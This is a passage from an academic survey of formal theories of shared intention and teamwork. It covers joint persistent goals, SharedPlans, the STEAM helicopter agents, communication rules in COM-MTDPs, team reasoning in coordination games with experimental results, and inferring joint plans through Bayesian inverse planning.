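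If a formal model required common knowledge, almost no team that coordinates through unreliable messages would count as having shared intentions, not even teams that cooperate well. A better model would specify how many levels of belief the agents need and how confident they must be at each level.

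## Joint commitment and the duty to inform teammates

A memoryless policy can't represent an agreement if the model's state leaves out the past. The policy is the same for crate-pushing robots that agreed by radio and for those that merely had matching factory settings. A robot following it may head for the same goal at every step, but only because the policy selects that goal in each state, not because the robot settled anything earlier.

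A model of commitment needs a record of what the agents have agreed and rules for when they may drop an agreement. The record could be an extra variable in the state, like the coin toss the two robots used to choose which side to push. Policies in a Dec-POMDP depend on everything an agent has observed, so they can take past agreements into account, but they don't mark which ones are still in force. The rules for dropping an agreement are harder to state because teammates can find out at different times that a goal has been achieved or is hopeless.

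### The convoy

In *Teamwork* (1991), Cohen and Levesque contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time, and signs and rules coordinate them, but nobody would call it teamwork. Drivers who decide to travel somewhere as a convoy seem to act more like a single agent.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses an example of a failed convoy to work out what a convoy needs. One driver leads and another follows until the follower knows the way home. Each intends to do this as long as the other does, and they mutually believe that they both intend it. These conditions are roughly Tuomela and Miller's account of shared intention.

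The arrangement breaks down when one driver learns something privately. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in the agreement stops him from speeding away. If the follower recognises the road, she has what she wanted and can pull over.

The convoy can break up even if neither of these things happens. When the leader makes a turn, the follower may wrongly conclude that he has given up. When the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that she knows the way and drive on. She may even keep driving a faulty car because she fears that he would misread a stop. Good intentions don't prevent this, because each driver has to guess how the other will interpret any unexpected move.

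### The joint persistent goal

Levesque and colleagues start with one agent's commitment. BEL(x, p) means that x believes p, GOAL(x, p) that x has p as a goal, and MB(x, y, p) that x and y mutually believe p. ◇p means that p is true now or at some later time, and □¬p that it will never be true. An agent x has a persistent goal p, relative to a reason q, if

- BEL(x, ¬p): x believes that p is not yet true,
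- GOAL(x, ◇p): x wants p to become true, and
- x keeps that goal until BEL(x, p), BEL(x, □¬p) or BEL(x, ¬q). In other words, x keeps it until x believes that p is achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it has gone.

Replacing belief with mutual belief throughout is not enough to extend this to a team. The team would have to keep its mutual goal until everyone mutually believed it was achieved or impossible, but a member who privately learns that it is impossible has to drop it before then. Letting the team drop the goal as soon as mutual belief in it lapses would be no better, because any doubt about a teammate would end the agreement.

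The solution is a weaker goal that a member can keep after learning the truth. An agent x has p as a weak goal with respect to y if one of these holds:

- ¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p): x is still pursuing p.
- BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p)): x believes that p is achieved and wants this to become mutually believed.
- BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p)): x believes that p is impossible and wants this to become mutually believed.

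Smith and Cohen's *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (1996) adds a fourth case, in which x believes that the reason q no longer holds and wants this to become mutually believed.

Two agents then have a joint persistent goal p if

1. they mutually believe that p is not yet true,
2. they mutually believe that they both want it to become true, and
3. until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal.

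Suppose the robots have such a goal, and Robot 1 finds that someone has bolted the crate to the floor. An agent's goals must be consistent with its beliefs, so Robot 1 stops wanting the crate to move, and the joint persistent goal ends. But the third condition still requires each robot to have the weak goal, because the robots don't yet mutually believe that the task is impossible. Robot 1 can no longer have the weak goal in its first form, since it thinks the crate will never move. It must therefore want the robots to mutually believe that the task is impossible, and it keeps wanting this until they do. The proof assumes that Robot 1 doesn't change its mind about the bolts. The usual way to achieve mutual belief is to send a message.

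Robot 2 keeps pushing even if it suspects a message is on the way. Levesque and colleagues argue that this is rational, because Robot 2 can count on its partner to tell it eventually if it is wasting its effort, and hardly any joint project would survive if everyone quit at the first suspicion. In the convoy, the follower who recognises her road has to signal before she turns off, so the leader can assume she is still behind him until she signals.

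Agents with a joint intention must also mutually believe, throughout the action, that they are performing it. This explains many of the short remarks people make while cooperating, such as "ready" at the start and "uh-huh" along the way. Each agent's intention to do its own part can still depend on the others doing theirs. For example, someone who has agreed to help lift a piano can refuse to lift one end if nobody is at the other.

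Investigators can also measure whether an agent acts on the duty to inform. Suppose the outcome is that Robot 2 learns that the crate can't move. If Robot 1's message arrives with probability 0.8 and Robot 2 would otherwise find out by itself with probability 0.1, Robot 2 has a 0.82 chance of learning this if Robot 1 sends the message and a 0.1 chance if it doesn't. Robot 1's scope is the difference, 0.72, and its intention-quotient is 1 if it sends the message and 0 if it drives off. The robots with matching factory settings have no reason to report anything, so this test could separate them from the robots that made an agreement. But a robot that broadcasts every fault to everyone in range could also pass without having made an agreement.

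### Desertion, and how teams begin and end

The definition has the odd consequence that nobody can break a joint commitment, because breaking it shows that there wasn't one. Suppose Robot 1 finds the bolts and leaves with no goal of letting Robot 2 know. Its weak goal has lapsed too early, so the third condition was false from the start, and the robots never had a joint persistent goal. Levesque and colleagues use this reasoning against their first attempt at a definition, but it also applies to their final one.

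Gilbert holds that a deserter violates a commitment that really existed, which is why the others can complain. Her view fits ordinary speech better than the 1990 definition does, and is easier for an investigator to use, because under that definition nobody can be sure that two robots are committed until the job is over. A model could avoid this problem by basing commitment on what the agents are disposed to do when they make the agreement, and treating later desertion as a change in that disposition.

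In Smith and Cohen's account, an agent that requests an action also takes on the persistent form of the weak goal immediately, so it must report any relevant discovery even before the other agent answers. A refusal frees the requester from this commitment. A confirmation commits the second agent too, and if both agents know that the request and the confirmation took place, they have a joint persistent goal.

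Once one agent has announced that the task is done and the other believes it, both can drop the goal of doing it, but they must still establish a mutual belief that it is done before the team can end. All of this assumes that agents are sincere, meaning that no agent wants another to believe something false. That may be reasonable for software from a single designer, but it is a strong assumption when the question is whether some agents were really cooperating.

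### SharedPlans

A joint persistent goal specifies very little about how the team will reach it. Both robots can be fully committed to moving the crate and still fail because one tries to push it north and the other south. SharedPlans, the main rival theory, focuses on the plan.

Grosz and Sidner's original version of 1990 was one of the targets of the convoy example. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, acknowledge that it didn't account for an agent's commitment to the success of a partner's actions, and they revise it. Their main example is a dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. To have a collaborative plan for this, they need

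- mutual belief in a recipe, meaning a set of actions that would add up to the dinner,
- individual intentions that the dinner get made and that the other person succeed with their part, and
- a plan for each part, which is individual for the appetizer and the lasagna and collaborative for the dessert.

The second item needs a special kind of intention. Kate can *intend to* make the appetizer because it is her own action. She must believe that she can do it, and the intention commits her to working out how. She can't intend to make Dan's lasagna, but she can *intend that* he be able to make it. This doesn't directly commit her to finding a way to make that happen, but it does rule out conflicting intentions, so she shouldn't plan to use the only suitable pan when he needs it. It can also lead her to form new intentions to act, for example to help him or tell him how things are going.

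Plans in this theory are usually partial. Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs without having found a recipe, and she and Dan may not have decided who will do some of the work on the dessert. Their plan becomes more complete as they reason and talk, and less complete if something goes wrong. If nobody has taken on a task, each intends that somebody do it, which gives them a reason to volunteer or to persuade someone else. Kate only needs to know that Dan has or can find a way to make lasagna, not what it is.

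Joint intentions theory and SharedPlans both analyse teamwork in terms of what individuals believe and want, so neither needs Searle's primitive we-intention. Joint intentions theory includes the duty to inform in its definition of a joint persistent goal, whereas in SharedPlans an agent has to derive it. Tambe explains the derivation in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). An agent who knows that the first step of a plan is finished intends that the team do the second. The team can't start the second step until everyone knows that the first is finished, so she tells them.

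This takes more work, and it gives an agent no reason to speak after the last step, when nothing follows, unless the agent has some other intention, such as sparing a teammate useless effort. But the same reasoning can also lead agents to send messages that joint commitment doesn't require. Scouts who intend that their company attack from a good position have a reason to report where the enemy is, not just that they have finished scouting.

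### STEAM

Tambe turned these theories into a working system after a series of failures by agents flying simulated helicopters in military training exercises. Programmers had written the agents' coordination plans by hand. In one exercise, a commander finished an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. Programmers had to add a special rule for each failure, and new failures kept appearing as the teams grew.

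STEAM (a Shell for TEAMwork) gave the agents general rules for teamwork instead. Before starting a team activity, the leader broadcasts a request and the others confirm. An agent that privately learns that the activity is achieved, impossible or irrelevant must update the team's shared beliefs before ending it, so a commander can no longer fly home without telling the team. Tambe took the idea of a hierarchy from SharedPlans, in which the team forms joint intentions for steps as well as for the whole mission. If a member can't do its part and the team depends on it, the others look for a replacement or abandon the mission together.

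Telling everyone everything was expensive, so Tambe made communication selective. Let τ be the probability that teammates don't already know a fact, C_mt the cost of miscoordination if they don't, and C_c the cost of a message. If ending the activity is worth B, speaking yields B − C_c and silence yields B − τ·C_mt on average. An agent therefore speaks only if

τ · C_mt > C_c

Pilots in clear weather don't announce that they have passed a waypoint, because the others have probably seen it and little depends on it. They do report enemy tanks, since a misunderstanding about those could be disastrous.

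In the helicopter simulations, teams that always communicated sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as teams that used the rule. The teams that always communicated could not run in real time on the available computer with more than six or seven agents, depending on the mission. Teams that communicated only when miscoordination would do serious harm sometimes got stuck on the way to the battle. The same 283 rules worked in a second helicopter mission without additions, though a simulated football team used only 110 of them. These results show that the theory can guide a practical system, but they don't measure how close the system came to the best possible teamwork.

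### Comparing communication rules with the best policy

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) provides a standard for judging communication rules. Its model, the COM-MTDP, extends a Dec-POMDP with messages that carry a reward penalty. At each step the agents observe, send messages, update their beliefs and act. They share one reward, and a policy can depend on everything an agent has seen and heard. Since a communication rule is part of a policy, its expected reward can be compared with that of any other rule.

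In the test, two helicopters cross enemy territory, where a radar unit is hidden at one of eight positions. The escort can destroy the radar on reaching it. The transport can't, so it flies very low at half speed until it knows the radar is gone. It may see the destruction, with a probability that depends partly on its distance from the radar. Otherwise, the escort can tell it, but sending the message reduces the team's reward. The team earns reward for each step a helicopter spends at the destination, so it also loses reward when the transport flies slowly.

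Pynadath and Tambe varied the message cost and how easily the transport could see the destruction, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They tested two rules based on joint intentions. One, from a system by Nick Jennings, has an agent report success as soon as it believes the team has succeeded. The other is STEAM's inequality, which they tested with two settings for the cost of miscoordination. They also tested a policy of never reporting. The table shows how much expected reward each policy lost relative to a "locally optimal" escort, which calculates whether to report the success when it learns of it.

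| Rule | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always report (Jennings) | 1.000 | 0.161 |
| Never report | 0.700 | 0.160 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.587 | 0.063 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.587 | 0.083 |

On average, always reporting was no better than never reporting, partly because the settings chosen for the average gave equal weight to low and very high penalties for sending a message. Always reporting did worst when the penalty was high and the transport was likely to see the destruction anyway, and never reporting did worst in the opposite conditions. STEAM usually followed the better of the two policies, but in any one setting it either always reported or never did. The locally optimal escort could report despite a high penalty if the transport still had a long way to go. STEAM also tended to communicate too much when the penalty was high and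 the transport was unlikely to see the destruction. Tambe had noticed an instance of this earlier and treated it as an exception.

A search through all policies found one that improved on the locally optimal escort by another 0.011 on average and 0.120 at most. Under this policy, when the transport was likely to have seen the destruction, the escort waited one step to see whether the transport sped up, and sent a message only if it was still flying low. Nobody had programmed the escort to infer the transport's beliefs from its movements. The search took more than 150 minutes for each setting, while the locally optimal rule took less than 5 seconds.

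Even the locally optimal calculation grows exponentially with the number of steps, whereas STEAM's takes constant time. Finding the best complete policy is NEXP-complete, as it is for a Dec-POMDP, when sending messages reduces the team's reward. If messages carry no such penalty, it is optimal for the agents to tell each other everything they observe, which makes planning much easier. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, like that of a single agent with partial information, or only P-complete if the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state.

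### Whether mutual belief is worth having

The helicopter results support the objection that the burden of reaching mutual belief can be too great. In many settings, the locally optimal escort sometimes stayed silent, so the team did not reach mutual belief. Tambe had already replied that the theory requires a commitment to reach mutual belief, not necessarily a message. An agent can rely on what its teammates are likely to have seen. This reply accounts for an escort that waits to see what its partner does, but not for one that leaves the transport uninformed because the burden of telling it outweighs the benefit.

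Pynadath and Tambe value mutual belief only for its effect on the team's performance. That seems right for designing teams. It also suggests changing the 1990 definition, which treats an escort that stays silent for the team's benefit as if it had deserted. A weak goal could require agents to inform each other only when the expected benefit to the team outweighs the drawbacks of communicating, which is close to what STEAM does. An investigator would then need to know how the agents judged those drawbacks.

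Sometimes agents can't reach mutual belief at all. The helicopter test doesn't address this, because its messages always arrive at once and everyone knows that they do. Levesque and colleagues also assume that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief, and set aside cases where communication is impossible. Without that assumption, if a radio failed after the robots had made their agreement, it could follow that they had never been committed, by the same reasoning as for a deserter.

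They mention one way around this problem, which is to use the reason q as an escape clause. The robots could agree to move the crate by noon, and mutually believe at noon that the agreement has expired. If both have reliable clocks, they don't need to exchange a message. The deadline limits how long a robot can keep pushing a bolted crate, but any effort before then is still wasted. STEAM's leader repeats a request if no answer arrives in time. This makes success more likely but, as in the coordinated attack, can't guarantee mutual belief, and Tambe leaves the general problem open.

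### Commitments as a changing record

*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) models the record of commitments as a geometric structure. Individual commitments are points, and joint commitments are the shapes that connect them, such as a line for two people or a filled triangle for three. Actions can create, cancel or change commitments by altering the structure.

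In one example, Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a small party. If Carla says she can't come, she is committed to staying away. If she doesn't reply, she has no commitment either way, and the structure leaves her out. If each pair privately agrees to attend, there are three pairwise commitments but none that binds the whole group, like a triangle with its edges drawn and its middle empty. Attendance records alone would not show whether the three had a group commitment or only pairwise ones.

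In this logic, a group G is jointly committed to φ in a configuration if all of G's members are present there and φ holds in every configuration where they make the same choices. Two people can therefore be jointly committed to something that neither is committed to individually. Gilbert would welcome this, but it is impossible with a joint persistent goal because each member always has a persistent goal too.

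The logic also avoids the problem of the deserter, because whether a group is committed now doesn't depend on what its members do later. But its commitments are less like goals than joint persistent goals are, since those require the agents to believe that the goal is *not* yet achieved. In this logic, the configurations where φ must hold include the one in which the group is committed, so the group can't be committed to φ while φ is false. The logic is therefore better suited to recording what people have settled on, such as who is coming to the party, than to describing how a team keeps working on something it might fail to do.

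## Team reasoning and the choice between joint plans

Commitment keeps a team working towards a goal, but it doesn't determine which plan the team follows. Suppose again that the crate moves with probability 0.9 if both robots push side A and 0.6 if both push side B. Two fully committed robots that can't communicate could sensibly push either side, as long as each expects the other to do the same. The theory of team reasoning is meant to explain how people in this position find the better plan, and some of its supporters think it also explains what makes an intention shared.

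### The Hi-Lo game

Game theorists study this problem in a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 10 if both choose High and 1 if both choose Low. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, since neither player gains by switching alone. If a player expects the partner to choose High with probability p, choosing High is worth 10p on average and choosing Low is worth 1 − p. High is therefore better only if 10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11.

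That threshold is low, but a player who reasons individually has no grounds for believing that the partner will meet it. Gold and Sugden (2007) argue in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* that even perfectly rational players with common knowledge of each other's rationality can't deduce that they should choose High. Both players prefer that they both choose High, but each controls only one choice and should choose High if the other will choose High, and Low if the other will choose Low.

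In practice, people nearly always choose High. Gold and Sugden cite an experiment in which 56 students played two versions of the game, one where High paid ten times as much as Low and one where the ratio was only 10 to 9. In each version, 54 of them chose High.

The players in Hi-Lo always receive the same payoff, so the game is a very small Dec-POMDP. Giving a team a common reward therefore doesn't explain how its members choose between joint plans.

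### Beliefs and altruism

In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) consider two ways to explain the choice of High without team reasoning. One is to assume some probability for the partner's choice. If the partner is equally likely to choose either option, High is worth 5 on average and Low 0.5. But a rational partner would make the same calculation and be certain to choose High, so the assumption was false. The result also depends on the starting probability, which neither player can justify. A player who assumed a 1 in 20 chance of the partner choosing High would choose Low, and a partner who reasoned the same way would choose Low too.

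The other explanation is altruism. Suppose each player gives 60% weight to their own payoff and 40% to their partner's. The High pair is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10, as before. Since the players' payoffs are always equal, no choice of weights can change which option is better. If each player cares about the sum of the two payoffs, all the payoffs double and the problem remains.

Altruism can explain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Colman and colleagues' version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does. With the 60/40 weights, cooperating is worth more than defecting against both a cooperator (3 versus 2.8) and a defector (2.2 versus 2). But changing the payoffs this way can't explain the choice of High in Hi-Lo, which is a good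 reason to think that team reasoning is more than individual reasoning with more altruistic preferences.

### How team reasoning works

A team reasoner asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" In Gold and Sugden's simplest version, a member of a group S reasons from four premises:

1. I belong to S.
2. Everyone in S identifies with S.
3. Everyone in S wants to maximise the team's payoff, U.
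4. One joint plan, A, gives a higher U than any other.

The conclusion is "I should do my part of A". The last three premises must be common knowledge in the group. Identifying with a group means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective. In Hi-Lo, the best joint plan is for both players to choose High, so each chooses High without first estimating p.

If S contains only the person reasoning, the same steps describe ordinary individual choice. Gold and Sugden conclude that anyone who accepts individual reasoning should accept the team version too, unless they think the idea of a group agent makes no sense. They claim only that individuals can reason in this way, not that the group has a mind. The two forms of reasoning can lead to opposite choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Gold and Sugden deny that this is a contradiction, because each form starts from a different premise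 about who the agent is.

Michael Bacharach's version, from the 2006 book *Beyond Individual Choice*, allows for people who don't identify with the group. Each player independently reasons as a team member with probability ω. Those who do look for the plan that is best for the team, given how everyone else will behave. As an illustration, suppose that people who don't reason as a team always choose Low in Hi-Lo. If the team reasoners choose High, each player's expected payoff is

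10ω² + (1 − ω)²

The first term covers two team reasoners, and the second covers two players who both choose Low. If the team reasoners choose Low as well, everyone gets 1. The plan to choose High is therefore better for the team only if ω > 2/11. This is higher than the individual threshold of 1/11 because the plan covers both players, and either of them might choose High alone.

Robert Sugden's version puts more weight on assurance. A person commits to team reasoning, but the commitment leads to action only if the members have reason to believe that the others have made it too. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that takes effect once enough countries have ratified it. The assurance could come from public promises or from experience. People who live where strangers usually give each other directions have some reason to expect the practice to continue.

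Sugden's version is also easier to apply to agents with unreliable communication. The simplest version requires common knowledge, which the generals in the coordinated attack problem can never obtain by messenger. His requires reasons to believe at every level, but these reasons can come from a shared history and don't have to guarantee that the belief is true. Two robots that have pushed side A together for a year could have such reasons even if their radio sometimes fails.

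### Intentions that come from team reasoning

Gold and Sugden argue that an intention is collective because of the reasoning that produced it. They compare two pairs of Hi-Lo players who all choose High. In one pair, each player assumes the other is equally likely to choose either option, and so picks High because it has the higher expected payoff. In the other pair, each player reasons as a member of the team. Every player intends to choose High, but only the second pair's intentions are collective.

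Gold and Sugden developed this account partly because they think earlier ones don't separate shared intentions from the individual intentions behind a Nash equilibrium. Their main example is Hawk-Dove, in which two people compete for a resource. If both play dove, they share it and get 2 each. If only one plays hawk, the hawk takes everything and gets 3, while the dove gets 0. If both play hawk, they fight and get −5 each. Suppose everyone knows that people in the first player's position nearly always play hawk and people in the second player's position nearly always play dove. Each player then intends their own action and correctly expects the other's. Gold and Sugden argue that these players have a we-intention according to the core of Tuomela and Miller's analysis, although one is simply taking the resource from the other.

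They make the same argument about two people who defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma and deplete a fishery. But they acknowledge that Tuomela and Miller apply their analysis only to joint social actions, and require each person to act in order that the whole joint action succeeds. Someone who overfishes because it pays better whatever the other person does probably fails that test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* also says that, strictly speaking, the analysis doesn't count every Nash equilibrium as shared activity, because players in a Prisoner's Dilemma don't see themselves as doing their parts in anything.

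So the objection fails as a literal counterexample, but it shows how much depends on the meaning of "part". Team reasoning gives the word a definite meaning, since a person's part is whatever the best joint plan assigns to them. It also gives a plausible answer about Searle's business graduates, who would share an intention if each had concluded that universal selfishness was the best plan for humanity and had become selfish to carry it out.

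Gold and Sugden regard Bratman's theory as complementary to team reasoning. Two people who intend that their subplans mesh still have to choose between sets of subplans that would mesh equally well, and they could use team reasoning to choose. But how an intention forms doesn't determine how long it lasts. A team reasoner who later loses interest may drop the plan without telling anyone, so a model of shared intention would still need rules about commitment.

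### Experiments

Colman and colleagues tested team reasoning on 81 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for money. In the first experiment, each person chose how much to give themselves and an unknown partner, who faced the same choice. In a story about raising funds for charity, one option gave £5 to the chooser and £6 to the partner, and another gave £6 to the chooser and £4 to the partner. Each would earn £11 if both took the first option, compared with £10 if both took the second. The first option was chosen by 59% of people and the second by 35%.

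This result doesn't show that people reasoned as a team. The first option adds £11 to the pair's total and the second adds £10, so someone who wanted to maximise the total would take the first whatever the partner did. *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, a published comment on the experiments, makes the same objection, that the design can't separate team reasoning from a preference for helping others.

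The second experiment used five abstract games with three options each. If both players chose C, they did better than if both chose E, but (E, E) was the only Nash equilibrium. The last column of the table shows the best choice against a partner who picks at random, calculated from the payoffs.

| Game | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E | Best against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | D |
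| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | E |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | C or D |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | C |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | E |

A majority of players chose C in every game, and at least three-quarters of those who did expected their partners to choose it too. They could have earned more against a partner who chose C by choosing something else, so they weren't simply maximising their own payoffs. Colman and colleagues take this as strong evidence for team reasoning.

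In Games 1, 2 and 5, most of the people who didn't choose C chose the best option against a partner who picks at random. In Game 4, C was that option, and the share choosing it rose to 86%. This fits the comment's suggestion that some participants reasoned as a team while others thought only a step or two ahead. Altruism could also explain the choices of C, since in all five games a person who expected their partner to choose C and wanted the highest total payoff would choose C.

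Another rival explanation is that people treat their own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. A Hi-Lo player who expects a partner to match any choice compares only the two matching outcomes and picks High. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) object in *Team reasoning and collective rationality*, their reply to critics, that this explanation fails in simple games where the best joint plan requires the players to choose different actions. If one person has to push a crate while the other holds a door, expecting the partner to do the same thing does not help either of them choose a role.

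Games in which the players' payoffs are always equal give a cleaner test, because altruism doesn't change which outcomes a player prefers. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory, in which the least sophisticated players choose by impulse and the others respond to players they consider less sophisticated than themselves. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

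In one game, players earned money only if they picked the same item from a list of three 10s and a 9. The most common choice was 9. Team reasoning could explain this, because two people who each aim for "a 10" will pick the same one only a third of the time, which makes that plan worth about 3.3. But Bardsley and Ule (2017) point out in *Focal points revisited* that a person who expects their partner to choose at random could describe the options in the same way and also choose 9.

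They therefore tested a game in which the two explanations lead to different choices. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount. If they differ, both lose the larger number. The best joint plan is for both to pick 10. Against a random partner, a player who picks 10 loses 8 units on average, while a player who picks 2 or 3, the best choices, loses 5.2.

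Of 44 participants in Amsterdam, 64% picked 10 with a human partner and 7% picked 2 or 3. When a computer chose the partner's number at random, 14% picked 10. Participants were bad at finding the best reply to the computer, and their most common choice was 1. But the large difference between the two conditions makes it very unlikely that they had assumed human partners chose at random.

In a second experiment, 90 people had to solve a short arithmetic problem to find the best joint number, which was 7, 8 or 5 depending on the version. Between 46% and 50% picked it, so the appeal of the number 10 can't fully explain such choices. Each participant also played with a partner whose number a computer had set to the best joint choice. Of the 35 people who changed their number between the two conditions, 26 picked a lower one with the human partner, which suggests that some were hedging against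 mistakes.

These are the best results for team reasoning, although in each experiment between a third and just over half of the participants didn't choose as the theory predicts. We also can't tell from the choices how participants reasoned. A person who reasoned individually but expected everyone to go for the biggest prize would pick the same numbers. Bardsley and Ule would answer that individual reasoning doesn't justify that expectation, which is true, but people can still have it without justification.

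### When people think as "we"

Team reasoning begins only after people identify with a group, and its supporters disagree about how that happens. Bacharach thinks this depends on how a person frames the situation, and that the "we" frame tends to be prompted by games in which an equilibrium leaves everyone worse off than some other outcome. Donald Regan and others think morality or rationality requires people to identify with the group. Bardsley and Ule suggest that identification may come from a shared fate, since both players in their games always win or lose together.

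Colman and colleagues' first experiment gives some evidence that framing matters. In two stories about raising money for a cause, 59% and 49% of participants chose the team option, the one that was best for the pair, but only 23% and 22% did so in stories about a prize draw and online poker. The payoffs can't easily explain this, because people chose the team option less often where it was worth more. If both players took it instead of the selfish option, each gained £1 in the stories about a cause, £3 in the prize draw and £2 in the poker game.

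Petersson questions Tuomela's assumption that people can rationally choose to switch between the individual and collective perspectives. Gold and Sugden's account suggests why such a choice is difficult. Working out the best means to an end requires an agent whose end it is, so this kind of reasoning can't also determine whether that agent is "I" or "we".

Another problem is that two joint plans may be equally good. Colman and colleagues note that the theory gives no definite answer in this case, because the fourth premise requires a single best plan. Describing the options differently sometimes helps. In another of the 2010 games, players had to pick the same car brand from Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. The most common choice was Ford, presumably because it is the only ordinary brand. This works only if both players sort the brands in the same way, and it can't help with heads and tails,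 where both options are equally distinctive. People who do well at such games must rely on something else, such as a shared sense of which option stands out. Likewise, if sides A and B are equally good, the robots need a message, a convention or a coin toss they can both see.

### What a formal model must add

To represent team reasoning, a Markov game would also need to include the group each agent identifies with, the payoff the group is trying to maximise, and how likely each agent thinks the others are to identify with the group. It would need a rule for choosing between equally good plans, and a description of the events that make an agent start or stop reasoning for the group, such as a promise, a change of framing or a shared loss.

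The additions would change what the model predicts. If both robots have been pushing the worse side, B, neither has an individual reason to switch. But if each acts for the pair and is confident enough that the other does too, both will switch to side A.

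## Inferring a shared intention from behaviour

If two robots switch from side B to side A on the same day, they may have reasoned as a team, or each may have received a software update overnight. Reading their programs might show which happened, but an investigator often has only a record of what they did. People watching strangers also see only behaviour, yet they can often guess within a few seconds who is working with whom. Cognitive scientists have modelled how people do this, and a computer can use the same models to infer shared intentions.

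### Inverse planning

A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with the actions and works out which goal would explain them. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, build it on a "principle of rationality", roughly the expectation that agents choose sensible means to their goals. The observer lists the possible goals, calculates how an agent with each goal would probably act, and applies Bayes' rule:

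P(g | a₁ … a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g)

P(g) is the probability of goal g before the observer has seen anything, and each later term is the probability of one observed action if g is the goal. The observer then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

The action probabilities come from planning. If C_g(s, a) is the total cost of the best plan for g that begins with action a, most models assume that

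P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β C_g(s, a))

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the option with the smaller penalty. Suppose an agent can leave a room by two doors, and one is two steps closer to its goal. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and β is 1, the observer expects the agent to take the shorter route about 88% of the time. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and the observer learns nothing from its choice of door.

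*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a version that infers an agent's goal and beliefs together. That would help with the car that read 30 km/h signs as 80. A car whose goal is to drive at 80 would probably do so in every zone, while a car that aims to obey the limit but misreads 30 km/h signs would probably speed only in 30 km/h zones.

The intention-quotient needs the agent's whole policy and compares it with the best and worst ways of reaching one outcome. Inverse planning can work from a few actions, and it compares possible outcomes with each other. The probabilities it assigns to the listed goals always add up to 1, so some goal gets the highest probability even if the right one isn't on the list. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that such methods typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. Its own method, for robots that learn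 from demonstrations, instead represents the demonstrator's intention as an open-ended computer program.

### Testing for a joint plan

To find out whether agents are acting together, the observer needs hypotheses about how they plan as well as what they want. In an invented example, a robot reaches a doorway and waits for another robot to catch up. Waiting has probability 0.6 if the two are following a joint plan and 0.1 if they have separate plans. An investigator who starts with even odds gets

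P(joint | one wait) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

After a second, independent wait, the probability is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.1²), or about 0.97.

Each wait multiplies the odds of a joint plan by six, so the result depends heavily on the starting odds. If only one pair of robots in twenty works together, one wait raises the probability of a joint plan to 0.24 and two raise it to 0.65. This calculation assumes that the waits are independent. If the robot stopped twice because the same door was slow to open, the second wait adds almost no evidence.

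The numbers 0.6 and 0.1 are made up, but a planning model can supply real ones. In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016) do this for a simple video game. Two players move around a grid at the same time. A player loses a point for each attempted move and gains ten for reaching a square of their own colour, which ends the round, so both can score only if they arrive on the same turn. In one layout, each player's quickest route goes through the middle, where they collide, so they both score only if they go around the sides.

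No button in this game means "cooperate", so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues define cooperation by the kind of planning behind a player's moves. A cooperative player imagines a group agent that controls both players and maximises a weighted sum of their scores:

U_G = w U₁ + (1 − w) U₂

The player then carries out their own part of the group agent's plan. A competitive player maximises their own score, assuming that the other player heads for their own goal and ignores everyone else. After each round, a player compares how well the two kinds of planning predict what the other player did to decide whether to cooperate in the next round.

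Success can be poor evidence of cooperation, because in a pure coordination game both players may reach their goals by luck. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that in a social dilemma, where each player would do better by competing, only cooperative intentions are consistent with both players scoring. An investigator therefore learns most from situations where joint and separate plans would lead to different actions.

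The model also offers a way to choose between equally good plans, a problem team reasoning left open. In one layout, one player has to walk around the other. The walker earns 7 points and the player who waits earns 9, so an impartial group agent has no preference about who walks. After each round, the players infer which weight w best explains what they did. If the first player walked, they infer that the group favours the second, and the first is more likely to walk again. The model thus predicts that players who hold out will end up with a larger share. Where both plans give each player the same points, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise, the players prefer whichever plan worked before, though they still need some luck to succeed the first time.

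With three or more agents, the observer has to work out who is cooperating with whom. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, build descriptions of teams from three operations:

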